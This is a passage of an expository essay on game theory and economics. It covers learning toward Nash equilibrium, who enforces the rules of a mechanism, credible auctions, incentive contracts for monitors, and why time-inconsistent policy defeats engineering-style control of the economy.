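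One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability one-half.

1. Suppose that some uncoupled rule always leads to the equilibrium. Move player 1's probability slightly away from one-half, to y, and leave the others where they are.
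2. A small change in player 3's payoffs gives a new game whose only equilibrium is exactly this combination. In the new game, the rule must leave everyone at rest.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so her strategy must change in the same way in both. She therefore stays at y in the original game too.
4. The same argument applies to the other players, so nobody corrects her own deviations.
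5. If all small deviations died out exponentially, the region they fill would have to shrink. The rate at which it shrinks is the sum of the rates at which the players correct their own deviations, and that sum is zero. So the equilibrium isn't stable.

A player who knows her own payoffs and what the others are doing can tell whether she is making a best reply. Players already in equilibrium therefore know enough to stay there, but Hart and Mas-Colell show that this knowledge isn't always enough to reach one. Rules that rely only on this knowledge, called uncoupled rules, can reach Nash equilibria in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, and correlated equilibria in general. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a conservation law by which there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the way players reach it.

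Later work has found ways around some of the theorem's conditions. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) studies players who keep extra internal variables, for example to anticipate where the others are heading. Their rules are still uncoupled but can reach equilibria in which players randomise. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives an uncoupled rule that uses randomness to reach approximate equilibria.

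Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the restriction on what players know. Their rules can use everyone's payoffs, and still there is a game in which every rule fails:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Centre | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are Nash equilibria: top left, top right, centre right, centre middle, bottom middle and bottom left. Each is joined to the next, and the last to the first, by equilibria in which one player randomises, so together they form a closed ring. No rule can leave every equilibrium at rest and also make some quantity fall steadily along every path until the players reach the ring, where that quantity is the same everywhere. Such a rule would continuously squeeze the set of all strategy pairs into a thin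 tube around the ring, which is impossible because the tube loops around a hole and the full set is a solid region without one.

The theorem does not cover rules that use randomness, and it depends on a rare kind of game, since in most games the equilibria are separate and do not form a ring. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) extends it to approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than about 0.09 by switching strategy when payoffs run from 0 to 1. That version also covers games close to the one in the table, but it assumes that every approximate equilibrium is at rest.

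Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that under a weaker definition of convergence, the rule "pick a Nash equilibrium and move straight towards it" succeeds in every game. But following this rule requires first finding an equilibrium, which is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems for which computer scientists know no fast general method. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that always converges must be hard to compute in this way, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast solution. If they are right, a population can be sure of reaching an equilibrium only if whatever guides it can solve problems this hard.

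Simple rules still work in many games. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) considers players who switch to best replies but sometimes keep their current action. Leaving aside games with exact ties between payoffs, these players reach an equilibrium in which no one randomises in all but a vanishingly small fraction of the games that have one. For the other games, *Swim till You Sink* (2024) discusses taking the long-run behaviour as the solution. One candidate is a sink equilibrium, a set of action combinations that players who keep improving their replies can enter but not leave. In rock-paper-scissors it would include the whole cycle of replies.

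### What the population model leaves out

A person, unlike an animal with an inherited strategy, can take advice, but advising her requires a different model. Suppose she joins a population with 60 per cent hawks, where a hawk expects −0.4 and a dove 0.4. She should play dove. In a large population, her own choice hardly affects the mix, so she picks a row and the population supplies the columns, as the traffic did for the traveller. Asking what she should do therefore brings back the Cartesian separation.

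The modeller also has to supply the strategies and payoffs. Maynard Smith and Price considered raising the chance of injury per dangerous move from 0.1 to 0.9, which would make Hawk evolutionarily stable. Leaving out a strategy can matter as much as getting a number wrong. Funnel-web spiders fighting over a web first vibrate it, which reveals which is heavier, and the lighter one retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to a likely loser can make it win. A model with only hawks and doves leaves out the strategy "fight only if you are heavier".

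Selection may not even maximise payoffs. At the Nobel seminar, Reinhard Selten described genetic models in which average reproductive success falls until the population reaches an equilibrium. This can happen when two genes affect a trait, because sexual reproduction breaks up successful combinations. Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein compared evolution to a streetcar that may wait at many temporary stops. They proved, for a standard model with two genes, that only a Nash equilibrium can be the terminal stop, where no further mutation can change the animals' behaviour, but a population may never reach it.

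A similar difficulty arises with people. Binmore proposed that ideas and rules of thumb compete to be copied, and that those that make their hosts inconsistent die out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* reports the economist Robert Sugden's objection that a person's behaviour depends on many such ideas together, and that ideas that spread well separately may combine badly. Selection among ideas therefore doesn't ensure that people act as if they were maximising expected utility.

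Deliberation also returns if evolution acts on preferences instead of actions. Male elephants periodically go into musth, a state of aggression that they signal with a dark fluid running down the face. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that such a signal benefits the animal because it can't be faked and other elephants keep away. This works only if the others can adjust their behaviour to the animal they face. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari modelled this in 1992 with players who choose rationally given their preferences, which spread according to the material success they bring. Selection then explains what the players want, but the players again have to choose what to do. Learning rules raise the same issue, since a rule that predicts what other rules will do may spread while one that only imitates declines.

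Defenders of the evolutive route can reply that predicting behaviour never required players who deliberate. The economist Milton Friedman argued that firms behave as if they maximised profits because competition eliminates those that don't, whatever their managers are thinking. Weibull saw Nash's mass action as close in spirit to this argument. Aumann similarly held that Nash equilibrium is valid because it is useful in applications, not because of a philosophical analysis of its definition.

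This defence works best where the payoffs can be measured separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Sinervo and Lively could estimate how many mates each kind of lizard obtained and check whether each colour became more or less common as the model predicted. An economist who infers a person's payoffs from her choices, as Savage did, has to assume that those choices are consistent before making any prediction, and selection doesn't guarantee that they are.

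## Who enforces the rules of a mechanism when the enforcer is also a player?

A population can reach an equilibrium without any deliberation, but the rules of its game come from outside the model. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with choosing rules that would lead self-interested people to a result somebody wants, such as giving a painting to the person who values it most. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages or actions into an outcome.

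A second-price auction is a simple mechanism in which each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose two bidders want a painting that is worth $100 to the first and $60 to the second. If both bid their true values, the first bidder wins, pays $60 and gains $40. Bidding $80 would not lower her price, and bidding $50 would lose her the painting. If her rival had bid $110, she could have won only by paying $110 for something worth $100 to her. So bidding her true value is best whatever the other bidder does. Economists call an auction with this property strategy-proof.

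This argument covers the two bidders but not the auctioneer, who has to read the sealed bids, hand over the painting and collect exactly $60. The standard theory assumes that a designer outside the game sets the rules and carries them out faithfully. But an auctioneer who pretends the second bid was $99 collects an extra $39.

### The game around the game

Hurwicz (2007), one of the founders of mechanism design, examined this assumption in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He took the question from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put guards on an unfaithful wife because nobody could trust the guards.

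For Hurwicz, a mechanism consists of the permitted strategies and a rule for what physically happens when people use them. Adding the participants' preferences turns it into a game. A legislature can change the mechanism directly, but it can change people's payoffs only through the mechanism. People can also do things the mechanism doesn't permit, such as bribe, steal or refuse to pay. Hurwicz therefore places the designed game inside a larger "true game", which contains every feasible move, legal or illegal, and its actual consequences.

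Hurwicz disagrees with economists who say that Nash equilibria enforce themselves, because an equilibrium only rules out gains from switching to another legal strategy. The winner of the painting can't gain by changing her bid, but she might gain by paying a clerk $20 to lose her rival's envelope. A strong standard of enforcement would require every illegal strategy to be worse than some legal one, whatever the other players do. Hurwicz considers this too strict, because a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it.

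Enforcers are players in the true game too, and have illegal moves of their own. If each guardian needs another guardian, the chain never ends. Hurwicz describes several ways to stop it:

- Some rules need no human guardian. Spikes at the exit of a car park slash the tyres of anyone who leaves the wrong way.
- Some people, whom Hurwicz calls intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or respect to influence the guardians below them.
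- Voters can remove officials who fail to supervise their subordinates.
- Ambition can do the work of ethics. In one agency, staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up in turn. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting operation, which advanced their own careers.
- Guardians can form a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3.

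The evidence, which Hurwicz calls "casual empiricism", is enough to refute the claim that enforcement always fails, but not enough for a designer to predict when it will succeed. The circle works if watching a guard is enough to keep that guard honest, which is much of what Juvenal doubted. Hurwicz accepts that some societies can't implement some mechanisms, and gives Prohibition in the United States as a likely example.

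### Why do people follow a piece of paper?

A chess player can reach across the board and grab her opponent's king. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, uses this example to ask how a larger game can enforce the rules of a smaller one. The players follow the rules because cheating would damage their reputations in the rest of life. But the game of chess is not itself an equilibrium of the larger game, because an equilibrium would specify every move, and the rules let the players choose among legal moves. The larger game therefore has to sustain a set of strategies.

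Myerson's condition is that a player who expects everyone else to stay within the legal set does best by staying within it too. Game theorists call a set with this property a curb set, short for "closed under rational behaviour". The condition is weaker than Hurwicz's strong standard because it doesn't require anyone to obey the law when others break it.

Suppose that two officials can each follow an old constitution or a new charter:

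| | Other follows the constitution | Other follows the charter |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the constitution | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Follow the charter | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither document meets the strong standard, because each official would do better to switch if the other had switched. Both meet Myerson's condition, because if the officials expect each other to follow the constitution, each would get 2 less by breaking it, and the same holds for the charter.

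Myerson regards this multiplicity of solutions as an advantage of the theory. If the larger game had only one solution, culture and tradition could not affect a country's institutions, but they do. He explains their influence with the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that people choose because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. An established constitution is a focal point in this sense. Anyone can write a rival constitution, but acting on it is treason only because enough other people accept the existing one and will punish those who don't.

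Basu's *The republic of beliefs* applies the same idea to law in general. A speeding fine requires an officer to stop the car and a court to demand the money, and both could have done so before parliament passed the speed limit. Textbook economics treats the new limit as a change in the driver's payoffs, but once the model includes the officer and the judge as players, the law leaves the game unchanged. It can change behaviour only by changing what people expect of one another. The driver slows down because she expects the officer to stop her, and the officer stops her because he expects a reprimand if he doesn't. Basu uses this to explain why many laws in developing countries seem well designed but have no effect.

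Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021) tested the idea in *Republic of Beliefs* with an experiment that manipulated participants' beliefs about the legal environment. They concluded that introducing an anti-corruption law alone is not enough to move people to the desired equilibrium.

Basu's claim that laws never change payoffs follows from including everyone in the game. Even spikes in a car park are consistent with this claim, because installing them was already a possible move for somebody. Predicting which laws will change expectations is harder, and the idea of a focal point doesn't solve that problem.

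### An auctioneer who leaves no evidence

Expectations can deter cheating only if somebody would notice it. A bidder who offered $100 and has to pay $99 can't tell whether the auctioneer invented the $99 bid. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) mentions an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

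Akbarpour and Li make the auctioneer a player who wants revenue and talks to each bidder privately. She promises to follow certain rules and can break them only in ways that no single bidder would detect. They call a deviation safe if each bidder's experience has an innocent explanation, which means that it could have occurred under the promised rules if the other bidders had been different. An auction is credible if no safe deviation gives the auctioneer more expected revenue than keeping her promise.

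Their trilemma concerns auctions of a single object that maximise expected revenue and in which only the winner pays. The bidders' values are independent draws from one distribution, and that distribution must be regular, which means that v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) always rises with v. (F(v) is the probability of a value no higher than v, and f is the density.) No auction of this kind has all three of the following properties: it is static, meaning that each bidder acts once without learning what the others have done; it is strategy-proof; and it is credible. Three familiar auctions have two properties each, provided that the seller sets the best reserve price, below which she won't sell:

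| | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | yes | yes | no |
| First-price auction (the winner pays her own bid) | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending auction (the price rises until one bidder is left) | no | yes | yes |

Each is essentially the only auction with its pair of properties, though the proof for the ascending auction needs further technical conditions. The Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone claims the object, is credible but has neither of the other properties.

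The first-price auction is credible because a winner who bid $100 would notice a charge of $101. The ascending auction's credibility is more surprising, because an auctioneer can easily pretend that another bidder is still active. Suppose that values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, so the best reserve is $50, and that one of two bidders drops out at $60. The auctioneer can collect $60 or use fake bids to push the price to $80. The remaining bidder's value is between $60 and $100, so there is an even chance that this bidder will quit before the price reaches $80, and the expected revenue from faking bids is only $40. In the second-price auction, the auctioneer doesn't run this risk because she has already read the highest bid.

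The ascending auction is credible only because its reserve maximizes expected revenue. If the reserve were $20 and only one bidder remained at that price, the auctioneer could gain by pushing the price to $50. The bidder would pay it five times in eight, raising expected revenue from $20 to $31.25.

Akbarpour and Li consider some simpler remedies for the second-price auction. A neutral third party could run it, but auction houses usually earn a commission that rises with the price, to give them a reason to work hard. Reputation helps less than usual because safe deviations are those a bidder can't detect at once. Bidders could compare notes afterwards, but if even one refuses, the auctioneer can still cheat by misrepresenting that bidder's bid.

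The model also depends on an enforcer outside it. It rules out any cheating by the auctioneer that a bidder would notice, such as taking the money and keeping the painting. In reality, a court or an angry public has to punish such cheating.

*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the profit-maximising first-price auction is no longer credible when the seller has private information about her own cost. If values again lie between $0 and $100 and her cost is $20, her best reserve is $60. If the highest bid is $55, she would rather sell than keep the item, and the winner can't complain because a seller with a cost of $10 would have set a reserve of $55. Bidders who foresee this will bid less. A seller in a Dutch auction is likewise tempted to let the price fall below her best reserve. The ascending auction remains credible, and Banchio and colleagues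 add that announcing the reserve publicly can be enough to make static auctions credible again.

### Locking the bids

Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, get around the trilemma with a cryptographic commitment scheme. In the first round of their auction, every bidder sends an encoded bid that reveals nothing, and the auctioneer forwards all of them to everyone. In the second round, each bidder sends a key that can open the encoded bid to show only the original bid, and the auctioneer forwards the keys too. The auctioneer can no longer invent a bid of $99 after reading the bid of $100.

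The auctioneer can, however, lock in fake bids at the start and later open only the useful ones. Suppose one real bidder values the object at $1 or $2 with equal probability, and the reserve price is $1. An honest auctioneer earns $1. A dishonest one locks in a fake bid of $2. If the real bid is $2, she opens the fake one and collects $2. If the real bid is $1, she pretends the fake bidder has disappeared and collects $1. On average she earns $1.50.

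Ferreira and Weinberg make anyone who leaves a bid locked pay a fine to the winner. The auction can't stop whenever a bid stays locked, because a lost connection or a saboteur could then halt every sale. With a fine of $1, an auctioneer who cheats in the example earns either $2 or nothing, which averages $1, so she gains nothing by cheating.

The result requires a secure commitment scheme and an auctioneer without enough computing power to break it. Very high values must also be rare enough. For distributions with thin tails, such as the uniform, a fine equal to the reserve price is sufficient. But if the value exceeds x with probability 1/x, no fine is large enough, because the auctioneer can lock in fake bids so high that she seldom has to pay a fine and still gains on average. Somebody must also collect the fines, including those the auctioneer owes for her fake bidders.

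### A designer who cannot promise what she will do next

In the models above, the designer makes a promise that covers the whole sale. In models of limited commitment, she can choose part of the outcome freely after hearing from the participants, or choose a new mechanism in every period. Governments that can't commit to future policy have a similar problem.

Suppose a landlord rents out a workshop for two years, one year at a time. The tenant values each year at either $100 or $60, and only she knows which. If she agrees to a high rent in the first year, the landlord learns that her value is $100 and charges that much in the second. If she refuses and he concludes that her value is $60, she goes without the workshop for the first year but gains $40 in the second, when he charges only $60. So she will reveal a value of $100 only if the first year's rent is $60 or less, and a tenant with the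 lower value would accept that rent too.

A designer who can fully commit to the rules loses nothing by asking people for their private information and making it worthwhile for them to answer honestly. This is the revelation principle, and the landlord can't use it because he can't promise to ignore what he learns. The economists Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed in 2001 that a designer who can't fully commit, but deals with only one person, still loses nothing by asking for the information, though the person may answer truthfully only some of the time. They had already shown that this result can fail with several participants.

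In 2022, Laura Doval and Vasiliki Skreta made honest reporting possible again by separating the participant's report from the message the designer receives. The tenant reports her value to the mechanism, which sets this year's terms and sends the landlord a message that changes his beliefs only as much as the design allows. He then uses those beliefs to choose next year's mechanism. The tenant can report honestly because the landlord never sees her report. The theory therefore still assumes that the mechanism carries out this year's rules and keeps her report secret.

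### Testing the monitor

A designer who hires a monitor has to give the monitor a reason to check. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that provides this reason when monitoring takes effort and only the monitor sees the result. For example, a restaurant owner hires a man to check every night that the cash in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without checking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to check either.

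Her solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. He has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. Airport security uses the same method when it superimposes pictures of bombs on the inspectors' screens.

Rahman works out the payments in an example with a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Working costs Friday $1 worth of effort, and monitoring costs Robinson the same.

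1. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability 0.9 and to shirk with probability 0.1.
2. Separately, the owner asks Robinson to monitor with probability 0.2.
3. If Robinson was asked to monitor and Friday was told to work, a report that Friday worked earns Robinson $1.11 and Friday $5.
4. If Robinson was asked to monitor and Friday was told to shirk, a report that Friday shirked earns Robinson $10 and Friday nothing.
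5. In all other cases, nobody gets anything.

When Robinson monitors, he always knows the right answer, so he expects 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = $2, or $1 after the cost of his effort. If he doesn't monitor, he also expects $1, whether he always says "worked" (0.9 × 1.11) or always says "shirked" (0.1 × 10). He therefore can't gain by not monitoring, and slightly larger payments would make monitoring strictly better. Friday expects 0.2 × 5 = $1 for working, which covers his effort.

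The owner would like Friday to work all the time and Robinson to rest, and she can get as close to this as she likes. But if she tests Robinson by telling Friday to shirk only once in a thousand times, Robinson's reward for catching Friday has to be $1,000. She can never drop the tests completely, because Robinson would then know in advance that Friday is working.

Rahman's general theorem deals with the regress. Suppose the workers' deviations can be detected, at least statistically, when the monitor does his job. If the monitor deviates in a way that changes the pattern of reports for some combination of the others' actions, the owner can punish the deviation with a suitable test. If his deviation never changes the pattern, it reveals the workers' deviations just as well as proper monitoring does, so the owner can let him do that instead. The same reasoning applies to any deviation from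 the new behaviour. Because there are finitely many possible actions, the process must end at behaviour from which the monitor has no profitable deviation that escapes detection.

The contract fails if Friday tells Robinson what his instructions were, since Robinson can then report correctly without looking. It also requires an owner who keeps her word. If Robinson owned the business, he would have to pay Friday himself, so he would never confirm that Friday had worked. Rahman describes a version with two workers in which all payments are between Robinson and the workers. The owner then gains nothing by lying about her instructions, and Rahman concludes that nobody needs to monitor her. However, Robinson or one of the workers could still bribe her.

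### Can the guardians guard one another?

Bribery is also the main threat to a chain of guardians. Suppose a corrupt official would lose $100 if his monitor reported him, and the monitor would receive $40 for the report. Any bribe between $40 and $100 makes both of them better off. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers guardians who have no ethical motives and can make such deals with their neighbours in the chain. In this model, if rewards and punishments have an upper limit, monitoring is impossible and no one guards the guardians. Hurwicz's circle doesn't obviously escape this problem, since each guard has some indirect power over the guard who watches him, which gives them something to trade.

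Myerson looks for a solution in how governments treat their highest officials. He starts from a model by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, in which an official must stand to lose more from being caught than she can gain from abusing her power. If an abuse would bring her $10,000 and has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, she must have at least $50,000 in future rewards to lose. The state could recover the cost of these rewards by selling the office in advance. But the ruler would then have a reason to convict honest officials and sell their offices again.

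This temptation is hard to avoid in Myerson's own model. A ruler can't see whether a governor is corrupt but can see crises in her province, which are more frequent if she is. Suppose corruption is worth 6 a year to her and raises the expected number of crises from one a year to three. To deter corruption, the ruler must reduce her promised future rewards by 6 / (3 − 1) = 3 after each crisis. If rebelling would be worth 10 to her, the ruler must never let those rewards fall below 10.

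Suppose a crisis occurs when the ruler owes her 14. Reducing the debt to 11 would be dangerous, because another crisis would bring it to 8 and she would rebel. Instead, the ruler calls her to court and holds a trial with a random element. With probability 11/13 she returns to office with promised rewards of 13, and otherwise she loses everything. This lowers her expected rewards by 3, from 14 to 11. But the ruler always prefers to dismiss her, because a new governor will pay for the post, so somebody has to make sure that she gets her 11/13 chance of returning.

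In Myerson's account, the other high officials hold the ruler to his promises. They attend the trial, and if the ruler cheats one of them, they stop trusting him and start to abuse their own offices or rebel. The ruler therefore keeps his word to each official to keep the loyalty of them all. Because the whole court hears the evidence, bribing one neighbour is less useful than in Strulovici's chain, although nothing prevents a larger conspiracy.

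Here the regress does end in an equilibrium, with no further guardian above the group. But the same officials could also expect betrayal from the start, and then they would all abuse their power at once. Myerson expects trust because a faction whose members can't rely on one another will lose power to a rival whose members can. This is an argument from selection, like those about animals and firms, and it explains only why members of a ruling group keep their promises to one another. They could keep those promises and still rob everyone else, unless people outside the group, such as Hurwicz's voters, can remove them.

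## Why can a government not steer an economy as an engineer steers a machine?

A ruler needs his officials to believe his promises. Even a government with honest officials can have trouble getting the public to believe its promises, which is a problem because people act today on what they expect it to do later. Economists were slow to see how much these expectations matter. From the 1940s to the 1970s, many of them hoped to steer the economy with the methods engineers use on machines, treating the government as the controller and everyone else as the plant.

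### The economy as a plant

Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, trace this programme back to Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer who began applying electrical control theory to economic models in 1946. In 1949 Bill Phillips, another electrical engineer, built a hydraulic computer in which water running through tubes represented national income. In the 1960s economists took up optimal control, which looks for the controller that minimises the sum of all deviations from the target over time and the effort of correcting them. About 40 economists and 20 engineers met at Princeton in May 1972 to discuss what the method could do for economics. The US Federal Reserve had a model with hundreds of equations that produced a menu of simulated policies, and some economists wanted to replace the menu with the single best policy.

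Chatelain and Ralf reduce the approach to one equation, in which next year's excess inflation is A times this year's plus B times the gap between the central bank's interest rate and its normal level. Suppose A is 1 and B is −0.4. If the bank sets the rate half a point above normal for every point of excess inflation, next year's excess is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 times this year's, so 10 points shrink to 8 and then to 6.4. The chemical reactor's temperature followed an equation of the same form. But today's prices and wages can depend on what the central bank will do in the future, while the reactor's temperature does not depend on the engineer's future actions.

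### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists already knew that people can react to a forecast. Suppose that a candidate would get 70 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll, but that some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe. The candidate loses a quarter of a point for each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50. A pollster who publishes 70 will be wrong, because the candidate will get 65. If the pollster publishes 65 instead, the candidate will get 66.25. A forecast of 66 comes true, because 70 − 0.25 × 16 = 66.

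In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that under quite general conditions some forecast will come true even though people react to its publication. Let f(p) be the result when the published forecast is p, with both between 0 and 100. Then f(p) − p can't be negative when p is 0 or positive when p is 100. If f has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some p, and that forecast comes true. For several forecasts at once, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If a man always does the opposite of what a machine predicts, no forecast of his behavior comes true, because his response jumps. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert later objected that votes come in whole numbers, so f must jump in an election too. But with many voters who react at different points, the jumps would be tiny.

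This helps a forecaster, who needs only one forecast that comes true. But a government has to compare policies, and each policy has its own self-fulfilling forecast.

### The Lucas critique

In 1961 John Muth proposed that people's expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory, a hypothesis economists call rational expectations. In effect, everyone, like the pollster, makes a forecast that comes true when people act on it.

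In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised how economists used large economic models to compare policies. The models' equations contained numbers estimated from past data, such as how strongly output responds to inflation. Economists changed the policy in the model and left the other equations alone. Lucas objected that those equations summarise people's decisions, which depended on the policy people expected at the time.

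In one of Robert Lucas's examples, the slope of the relation between inflation and output depends on how erratic the money supply is. A baker sees the price of bread rise by 1 per cent more than she expected. If bread has become more valuable compared with other goods, she should bake more. If all prices are rising, she has no reason to. If surprises in the relative price of bread have a variance of 4 and surprises in general inflation have a variance of 1, she attributes 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent, of the rise to a change in bread's relative price. An economist who measures her response might advise the government to raise output with surprise inflation. But if erratic policy raises the variance of general inflation to 16, she attributes only 4/(4 + 16), or 20 per cent, of a rise to bread's relative price, and her response is a quarter of what the economist measured.

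The argument holds as long as people's expectations depend on how they perceive the government's policy, even if they lack perfect foresight. *Rational Expectations, the Lucas Critique and the Optimal Control of Macroeconomic Models* (Derakhshan, 2011) cites Willem Buiter for this point.

It is less clear how much the problem matters in practice. Robert Gordon replied in 1976 that economists could still predict the effects of some policy changes by using past changes or theory to work out how the numbers shift. In *Rational expectations forecasts from nonrational models*, Anderson let expectations adjust in two existing models, including the Federal Reserve's, and concluded that the problem could be very large. But Alan Blinder and other economists found little change in several key equations between 1960 and about 1980. Chatelain and Ralf point out that equations can remain stable when underlying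 changes offset each other. In their model, excess inflation would still shrink by a fifth each year if the bank responded twice as strongly while its interest rate became half as effective.

Chatelain and Ralf also think that Lucas overstated the case. They see the critique as a measurement problem, in which economists must separate the effect of interest rates on inflation from the central bank's reaction to inflation. The problem is difficult, but economists can in principle solve it with suitable data. This answers only part of the critique, because an economist could measure the baker's response perfectly under the old policy and still be wrong about the response under the new one.

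### A plan that nobody will want to finish

The problems described so far come from the government's ignorance, and better models might solve them. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government with a perfect model and the same goals as the public can still get bad results by choosing the best policy at each moment. Kydland and Prescott had set out to show that optimal control works when people have rational expectations, and they credit criticism from Christopher Sims with helping to change their minds.

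Their simplest case has two periods. Let g₁ and g₂ be the government's policies and x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions. Everyone wants to maximise S(x₁, x₂, g₁, g₂). The public's first decision depends on both policies, because people anticipate the second policy, so x₁ = X₁(g₁, g₂). The public's second decision depends on its first decision and both policies, so x₂ = X₂(x₁, g₁, g₂).

When the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened. A government that now chooses the best g₂ sets

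(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂g₂) + ∂S/∂g₂ = 0.

Kydland and Prescott call this policy consistent, because the government has no wish to depart from it when the time comes. A government that could fix g₂ at the start would also take into account how the prospect of g₂ affects x₁. Its condition has a further term on the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂g₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor is the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision, and the bracket is the value of changing that decision. Unless one of them is zero, the best plan differs from the consistent one. The best plan is then time-inconsistent, meaning the government will later want to abandon it even though its goals and the facts have not changed.

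Kydland and Prescott illustrate this with houses on a flood plain. Suppose that building there instead of inland is worth $20 million to the owners, that floods would do $100 million of damage, and that levees cost $60 million. Once the houses are there, the government should build the levees, which save a net $40 million. The owners know this, so they build and gain $20 million while taxpayers spend $60 million. If the government could commit itself never to build levees, nobody would build there, since they would risk $100 million to gain $20 million. In terms of the formula, the consistent policy leaves out the effect of expected levees on the decision to build.

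Patents pose a similar problem. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it is most efficient, but inventors who expect this will invent less. Kydland and Prescott observe that hardly anyone would take seriously the control theorist's solution, which is to allow copying. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last.

Robert Strotz had already described time inconsistency in 1956, using the case of a consumer who keeps abandoning her savings plans. He proposed that she either bind herself in advance or choose only plans she will follow. Her plans fail because her tastes change over time, whereas the government in Kydland and Prescott's model abandons its plans even though its goals stay the same.

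### Five per cent inflation for nothing

Their main example concerns inflation. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, is

u = 5 + (expected inflation − actual inflation),

so it falls below 5 only when inflation is higher than people expected when they agreed their wages. The government wants to minimise the loss u² + inflation².

If people expect no inflation, the government can choose inflation of 2.5 per cent, which lowers unemployment to 2.5 per cent. The loss is then 6.25 + 6.25 = 12.5. But people who foresee this will expect 2.5 per cent inflation, and the government's best choice then becomes 3.75 per cent. In general, its best choice is half the sum of 5 and the percentage rate people expect, so expected and actual inflation are equal only at 5 per cent.

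| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Promise of zero inflation, kept | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Promise of zero inflation, believed and broken | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Choosing policy afresh each year, called discretion here, doubles the loss without lowering unemployment. This happens even when the government is intelligent and far-sighted. When inflation is at 5 per cent, a government that reduced it on its own would only raise unemployment, because people have already agreed their wages.

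This changed an old debate. Milton Friedman had long argued that central banks should follow a fixed rule, such as a constant growth rate of the money supply. Fischer (1988) explains in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* that this argument had a logical weakness, because a central bank with discretion could follow any good rule and still be free to change it. But in the inflation example, that freedom causes the harm.

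### Does control theory really not apply?

When people have rational expectations, control theory can still be applied to economic planning if the list of things a government inherits includes its past promises. Kydland and Prescott's conclusion that there is "no way control theory can be made applicable to economic planning" under such expectations was therefore too strong.

In another example, an oil shock adds 5 points to this year's inflation. Firms set prices with next year in mind, so this year's inflation is next year's expected inflation, plus 5, plus the output gap (the percentage by which output is above normal). Next year the shock is over and people expect no further inflation, so inflation equals the output gap. The loss is the sum of the squares of inflation and the output gap over both years.

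1. With discretion, next year's government will choose zero for both. This year's government can do no better than an output gap of −2.5 and inflation of 2.5, and the loss is 12.5.
2. Suppose it can promise that next year's inflation will be m. Keeping the promise costs 2m² next year, since the output gap must also be m. This year's lowest possible loss becomes (5 + m)²/2.
3. The total is smallest when m is −1. This year has inflation of 2 and an output gap of −2, next year has −1 for both, and the loss is 8 + 2 = 10.

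Next year's government would rather choose zero and avoid the loss of 2. The usual method of optimal control works backwards from the last year and assumes that the government then does whatever is best, so it never finds the better plan. But treating m as part of the state, like the temperature of the reactor, gives two ordinary control problems. Next year's problem is to deliver m with the smallest possible loss, which is 2m², and this year's is to choose the output gap and m together.

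Albert Marcet and Ramon Marimon developed a general method of this kind that carries forward a penalty instead of the promise. In the example, next year's government faces a penalty of 4 for each point of inflation, because each point of expected inflation adds 4 to this year's loss. It then minimises 2m² + 4m and chooses −1 without being bound by the promise.

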